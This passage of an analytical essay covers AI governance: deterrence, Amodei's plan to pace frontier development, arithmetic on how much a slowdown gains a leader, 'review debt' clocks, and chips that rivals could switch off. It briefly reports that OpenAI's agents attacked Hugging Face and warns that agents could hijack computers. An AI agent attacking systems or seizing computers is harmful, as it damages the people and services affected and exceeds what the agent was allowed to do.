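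Agreed escalation ladders and inspections would probably make mistakes less likely. But MAIM also calls for both sides to leave their data centres exposed, and striking first is worthwhile only against an exposed target. Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives that would leave states less exposed. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the race is so dangerous because states expect whoever finishes first to have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. It is uncertain whether any state could withstand superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt it.

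### Amodei's call to slow down

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

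According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to slow AI development because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could hijack large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He hoped that slowing down would give companies "even an extra year or two" to make models safer before they became critically capable.

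His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

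Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some Anthropic researchers had already given stronger warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned days before the essay appeared and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to find flaws in its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

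Governments were much less receptive. Within three days of the essay, Donald Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

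If a company broke an agreed limit, its embedded evaluators could notice during training and report it, and competitors could then abandon their own limits. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the evaluators would have no power to stop the training. The researchers want supervisors who can halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run, and whom the company can neither pay nor dismiss.

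Nobody has an equally good way to catch a country. Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, modelled on the American-Soviet agreements that limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. If governments were as cautious about AI, they could agree to limit the number of chips long before they could agree to limit the speed of research.

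### What happens to the lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that it gives the lead to whoever doesn't. The size of its lead determines how much time a country can gain by slowing down on its own. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival keeps going at full speed. The rival catches up after twelve months. The leader has made six months' progress in that time, so the slowdown has gained six months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same six months.

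If the rival slows down too, the leader can gain more. Let *f* be the leader's new pace and *g* the rival's, both as fractions of the old pace, with *g* larger than *f*:

time gained before the rival catches up = lead × (1 − f) / (g − f)

If chip restrictions cut the rival's pace to three quarters while the leader goes at half speed, a six-month lead gains twelve months. This helps explain why Amodei combines slowing down with tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection against theft. Without them, a lead of six months could not buy the year or two he hopes for. (The formula leaves out theft and any acceleration from AI doing the research.)

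Chip restrictions also make an agreement with China harder. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. On that view, Amodei should have written more than one sentence about sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing.

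At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

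The arithmetic above implies that a failed attempt would shorten the United States' lead by the length of the pause. That loss would be limited, provided the United States could tell early enough that the negotiations had failed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic can restrain the race while taking part in it, since its own progress gives others a reason to hurry.

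Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, offers another reply, asking how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If such an advantage would not bring domination, a country loses little by slowing down. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it would, racing is also extremely dangerous, because a technology that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that lost control of it. They conclude that each side would prefer that both hold back, and would race only because it expected the other to. In that case, reliable verification could be enough to stop the race. But a leader who thinks winning is worth the danger would race even if certain that the other side had stopped, and Trump's remarks suggest that he may be such a leader.

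### Two published clocks

A company could adopt Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal on its own, publishing how long it takes to build and check each model, without losing any of its lead. The building time would run from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The checking time would be the length of a review by an independent team with full access. The team would have to define the review before starting, because there is no clear point at which anyone fully understands a model.

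In a hypothetical example, a company finishes a new model every three months, but its reviewers check one model at a time and need five months for each. The first review ends five months after its model is ready, the second seven months after its model is ready, and the third nine. When the third review ends, the company has just finished its sixth model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt".

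They do not treat the ratio of the two times as a measure of safety, because a review's length does not show how good it is. The company would also announce which checks it must complete before its next major step. If the company in the example had to wait for reviewers to finish with one model before it started training the next, it would produce a model every eight months instead of every three.

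A company could cheat by starting the first clock late or by defining the review too narrowly to cover the difficult questions. If the company kept its own clocks, outsiders might never find out, and could do little except criticize it if they did. A supervisor with the original records could catch a false start date in an audit, and a contract could let the supervisor block the next training run. But this binding rule would slow the company down, so the objection about losing the lead would apply again.

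### Chips that a rival can switch off

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way for countries to hold a veto over each other's AI projects without attacking anything. Each AI chip would contain a second, tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip was doing or stop it from working. In the simplest version, the chip would need a regularly renewed licence from each major bloc of countries, and any bloc could disable much of another's computing power by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive variant of MAIM. The veto is meant to let a country that is falling behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect countries to use it often.

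Such a veto could be quick only if the licences were short. A project with a three-month licence could run for up to three months after its rivals had decided to stop it. But short licences would let every bloc disrupt the others' economies with little notice, so countries might not accept them.

A country could break the agreement by tampering with the chips, corrupting the factory that made them or secretly producing chips without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished chips. Testing one in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. Smaller batches would usually go undetected, but a country would need many chips to train a powerful model in secret.

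Under an agreement in which the chips only reported what they were doing, other countries could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered cheating, so the cheat would gain only a small lead. If the chips enforced the limits themselves, no country could leave suddenly, but one that had secretly found a way round the limits might get far ahead while the others were still trying to unlock their own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating were enough to gain a decisive advantage, which they considered implausible in 2025.

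They also estimate when cheating would be worthwhile. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, values losing at nothing, and would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheated first. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. The gain disappears if there is a one-in-nine chance that the renewed race ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to anyone. A smaller chance would be enough if catastrophe were worse than losing. But a government that valued winning at three times the present balance would keep the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 56 per cent.

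The technology for a trustworthy version does not yet exist. Rival countries would have to agree on a design that none of them could secretly control, perhaps by putting two processors in each chip, one from each bloc. They would also have to register the advanced chips already in use, which have no such processor and which nobody could switch off remotely.
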